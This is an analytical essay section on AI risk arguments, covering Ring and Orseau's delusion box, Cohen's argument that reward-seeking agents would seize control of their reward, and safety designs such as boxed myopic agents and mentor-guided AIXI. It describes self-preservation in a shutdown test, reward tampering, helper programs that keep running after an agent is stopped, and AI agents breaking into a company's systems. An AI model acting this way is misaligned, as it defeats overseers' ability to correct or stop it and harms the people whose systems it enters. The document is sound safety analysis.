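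The next step in many risk arguments is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself. When a journalist asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Hinton had been describing a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it an email saying that the company was abandoning that goal and shutting the chatbot down, and explaining how it might copy itself to another server. A test like this can show that a model connects a goal with self-preservation when someone supplies both the goal and the means, but it is poor evidence of how often a model would do so without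 such prompting.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) concludes that agents modelled on AIXI acquire power even when it brings no immediate reward. Power here means empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different situations has 2 bits of empowerment, while one whose actions all lead to the same situation has none. The work is purely theoretical, and power in this sense can be harmless, since learning to open a door increases empowerment.

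### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, published in 2011, asked what an agent like AIXI would do if it could alter its own inputs. They split the world into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a "delusion box" between that environment and the agent. Each action has two parts. One part goes to the inner environment as usual, and the other is a program for the box:

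o = d(a, oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is the observation the inner environment sends, *d* is what the box does to it, and *o* is what the agent receives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. But the reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

The agent doesn't know at first whether it has a delusion box. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

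P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box. If the average is 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as necessary. AIXI explores too little to guarantee this and might never discover the box.

Building a goal into the agent doesn't prevent this if the agent judges success by its observations. Ring and Orseau consider a goal-seeking agent that values success half as much for each step it has to wait. If it would need ten steps to reach the goal but could fake success with three observations, it uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8%. An agent that tries to predict its inputs also uses the box, to send itself a sequence it can predict. An agent that seeks knowledge, by trying to rule out as many hypotheses about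 its environment as possible, is the exception, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its original code or becomes a simpleton that makes the box output 0 forever. An agent that sets the box to output 1 gets full reward while its code is intact and none afterwards, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and could make a place safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

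They call these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The equivalence with a survival agent applies to an agent that already knows its environment. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended. That doesn't make it safe for people, because it also has a reason to protect itself, and nothing in its utility function would stop it from running a harmful experiment.

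Legg and Hutter put the reward mechanism in the environment because their framework would be meaningless if the agent fully controlled its own reward. But the delusion box is also part of the environment, and the agent can use it to gain full control of its reward through ordinary actions.

A world with a delusion box is computable, so the formula includes it if its total reward is at most 1. An agent that uses the box then gets a higher Υ than one that does the intended task for less reward. Legg and Hutter's more accurate arrangement, with a separate goal system, has the same weakness if the agent can tamper with that system. Υ therefore measures success at the designer's task only where the agent has no easier way to get the reward.

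The encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* explains Hibbard's proposed remedy, which is to make the agent's utility depend on its model of the world instead of on its raw inputs. Such an agent predicts that a delusion box would change what it sees without improving the world, so it has no reason to use one. Hibbard compares this with caring about his health and relationships. The agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard notes that a bad one causes simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Designers must still specify what the agent should value in a model that it has to learn for itself.

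### Where does the reward come from?

As *From AGI to ASI* points out, AIXI starts without knowing how its environment works or what determines its reward, so it has to form hypotheses about both. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that agents of this kind could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose people reward an agent for winning simulated games of chess. The agent might consider two hypotheses: that reward comes from winning, or that it comes from the memory cell where a computer records who won. Both predict the same rewards until something changes the cell without a win. The agent can test them by interfering with the cell, and it may have a strong reason to do so. If it gives the second hypothesis a probability of 10%, and control of the cell would bring 1,000 extra units of reward over its lifetime,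 the expected gain is 100 units, so the test is well worth running even if it loses the agent one unit of reward.

Cohen lists the argument's six assumptions in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and considers how each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment. | It only tries to win at chess and never considers what produces its reward. |
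| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. | It is too pessimistic to experiment, or its designers keep it close to what people would do. |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward comes from a physical mechanism. | It has never observed anything but chessboards. |
| 4. A test that separates the two hypotheses is cheap. | It cares only about the near future, so even a short test costs a large share of its reward. |
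| 5. A feat is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions, unless some theoretical argument could rule it out. | Physical confinement makes such an argument available. |
| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one if the game is winnable. | AI never becomes that capable. |

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to test whether it can control its reward directly. The fifth makes that control possible, and the sixth means that people who try to prevent it will lose. Even an agent that already gets the maximum reward could use more resources to make an interruption less likely. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would "outcompete us" for resources such as energy, leaving people none for growing food.

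Cohen puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 39% or more, if people build artificial general intelligence by 2070. He gives what he considers optimistic probabilities for every way to avoid it: 20% that laws succeed, 28% that some smaller group stops dangerous AI, 3% that nobody is careless, and 10% that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously advanced agent that careless developers run. These add up to a 61% chance of survival. The figures are Cohen's own judgments and don't follow from the mathematics of AIXI.

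Some critics deny that training a system with reward gives it the aim of getting reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, and a system trained on chess may simply aim to win. They note that people don't generally try to maximise dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Cohen answers that people also have innate drives, and that a general agent needs to be able to pursue reward deliberately. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of several unfamiliar video games must use reward to learn what counts as success, then do whatever achieves it.

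The video games show that a very general agent must be able to pursue reward, but not that it will do so in every situation. Whether it does depends largely on how it chooses its actions. An agent that learns only by trial and error may never tamper with its reward if its first attempts go badly, whereas one that plans with a model of the world, as AIXI does, can foresee the benefit of tampering before trying it. The argument is therefore more worrying for systems that plan far ahead to maximise reward, and one would have to test whether a particular language model does this.

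### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen's list is useful to designers because they can try to break each assumption. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites Legg and Hutter in explaining why a sufficiently advanced reward-learning agent could count as a general intelligence. It then warns that the agent might take over the world to secure its reward. Cohen's design for avoiding this, Boxed Myopic AI, seals the agent and a human operator off from the outside world during each episode. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode, and any threat to the seal ends the episode. Cohen expects few developers to accept this inconvenience unless the law requires it.

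*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) changes the agent instead of its surroundings. It describes a pessimistic version of AIXI that sometimes hands control to one or more mentors, policies that the designers trust. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards from familiar behaviour, it avoids novel situations in which it can't rule out very low rewards, and leaves exploration to the mentors. Suppose a familiar plan yields a reward of 0.9, while a new scheme has a 99% chance of yielding 1 and a 1% chance of yielding −20 (invented figures). The new scheme has an expected reward of only 0.79, so the agent stays with the familiar plan.

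If the mentors are safe, the agent is safe in the sense that it avoids actions they would avoid. AIXI with a dogmatic prior is similarly cautious, but here the caution is protective, and the mentors can introduce better behaviour. The agent's safety therefore depends on whether its designers can find mentors who are safe and competent, including in situations that no mentor has faced before.

### Can intelligence come apart from values?

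Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. She rejects the idea that intelligence can be separated from a body and from values. If she is right, a superintelligent machine that pursues an arbitrary goal with perfect rationality cannot exist, and risk arguments fail if they depend on such a machine.

According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), which summarises a talk she gave, Mitchell thinks intelligence is hard to understand unless we view the brain as part of a body in a particular environment, but she doesn't think anything beyond the brain is responsible for intelligence. Her claim about understanding intelligence could be true even if a machine with no body were very capable. Chess programs already beat grandmasters without having any of their emotions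 or values.

AIXI also shows that the separation is at least logically possible. Its method of learning and planning stays the same whether the reward is for curing a disease or for spreading one. Having a body and integrated values wouldn't make a system safe, since people have both and some do terrible things. Bennett, who also ties intelligence to a body, expects general AI to be safer but more limited, though a limited system could still be dangerous.

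Mitchell's objection is more persuasive as a warning about prediction. AIXI's designer can choose any reward, but developers train language models on human writing, so the models' abilities and aims may develop together. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that dangerous combinations of abilities and aims are likely. Mitchell also warns against describing programs in human terms, such as saying that a program is "reading" a text. Hinton's remark that chatbots "want to survive like we do" is open to the same criticism. But a program that copies itself to avoid deletion is a practical problem whether or not it wants anything, so arguments about risk don't need the word "want".

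### Where the formula is silent

Others object that the failures most relevant to safety lie outside Legg and Hutter's formula. As Botworld showed, the formula gives no value to an agent whose success depends on the code that runs it. *Embedded Agency* adds that Emmy, who is smaller than her world, may create intelligent subsystems while reasoning, and then has to keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with her goals. Υ doesn't help with this problem, because it treats an agent as a single rule and ignores its parts.

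This objection is correct, but it doesn't affect every safety result. The formula covers the delusion box, because the box is part of the environment. To study changes to an agent's code, Ring and Orseau had to extend the framework, and they still assumed that an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code, so their agents can lose their programs but never run out of computing power. Likewise, a proof that a version of AIXI is safe in the ordinary interaction loop doesn't show that it stays safe if someone edits its memory.

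Some conclusions drawn from uncomputable formalisms also apply to computable agents, although a commenter on the essay *A rant against robots* warned against basing ideas about AI on such formalisms at all. For example, the threshold for using the delusion box holds for any agent that has the right beliefs and maximises expected reward, including one that an ordinary computer can run. Uncomputability is a more serious problem for guarantees of safety, since a computable approximation may lack a property proved for the ideal agent.

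### Can a system without a body do much harm?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao compares the fear of AI to a fear of ghosts. A critic on the LessWrong forum reads Rao as arguing that a language model trained on internet data won't be a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body could be. The critic replies that this is no reason to dismiss the danger, because Rao is only predicting that a different kind of AI will be dangerous.

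*A rant against robots* argues that robots are a misleading example of AI because the most influential AI systems are algorithms that control the flow of information. Every minute, YouTube's recommendation system takes in 500 hours of video and makes millions of recommendations, so people can check only a tiny fraction of what it does. An algorithm that could send messages over the internet and get a 3D printer to make killer drones would be more dangerous than any one of the drones.

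The essay also argues that software can be harder to stop than a robot, because a robot can be unplugged while stopping Bitcoin would mean shutting down the whole internet. One commenter objected that some programs, such as AlphaGo, run on a particular computer with an off switch. Another pointed out that AlphaGo was running on several computers when it first beat a professional Go player. Bitcoin is unusual because many people choose to keep it running, and a large AI model that needs a data centre may be much easier to switch off. But *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* warns that an agent could first launch a helper program elsewhere, which would keep running after the agent had been stopped.

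Another commenter defended the link between robots and AI, arguing that babies may develop general ways of learning, and even moral instincts, by controlling their own bodies. On this view, an AI without a body could still be intelligent, but its designers would have to build in much of what a body would have taught it. The essay's author replied that Legg and Hutter's kind of intelligence doesn't seem to require a body, and that what matters is how well an algorithm models the world and plans ahead. Even if the commenter is right about how a system acquires its abilities, that doesn't limit the harm it could do once it has them.

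A system doesn't need a body to cause harm through a computer network. The WannaCry worm, which didn't use AI, disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service in May 2017. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. To cause physical harm, a system would need people or machines to act for it, so the danger also depends on what equipment it can control and whom it can persuade, pay or deceive.
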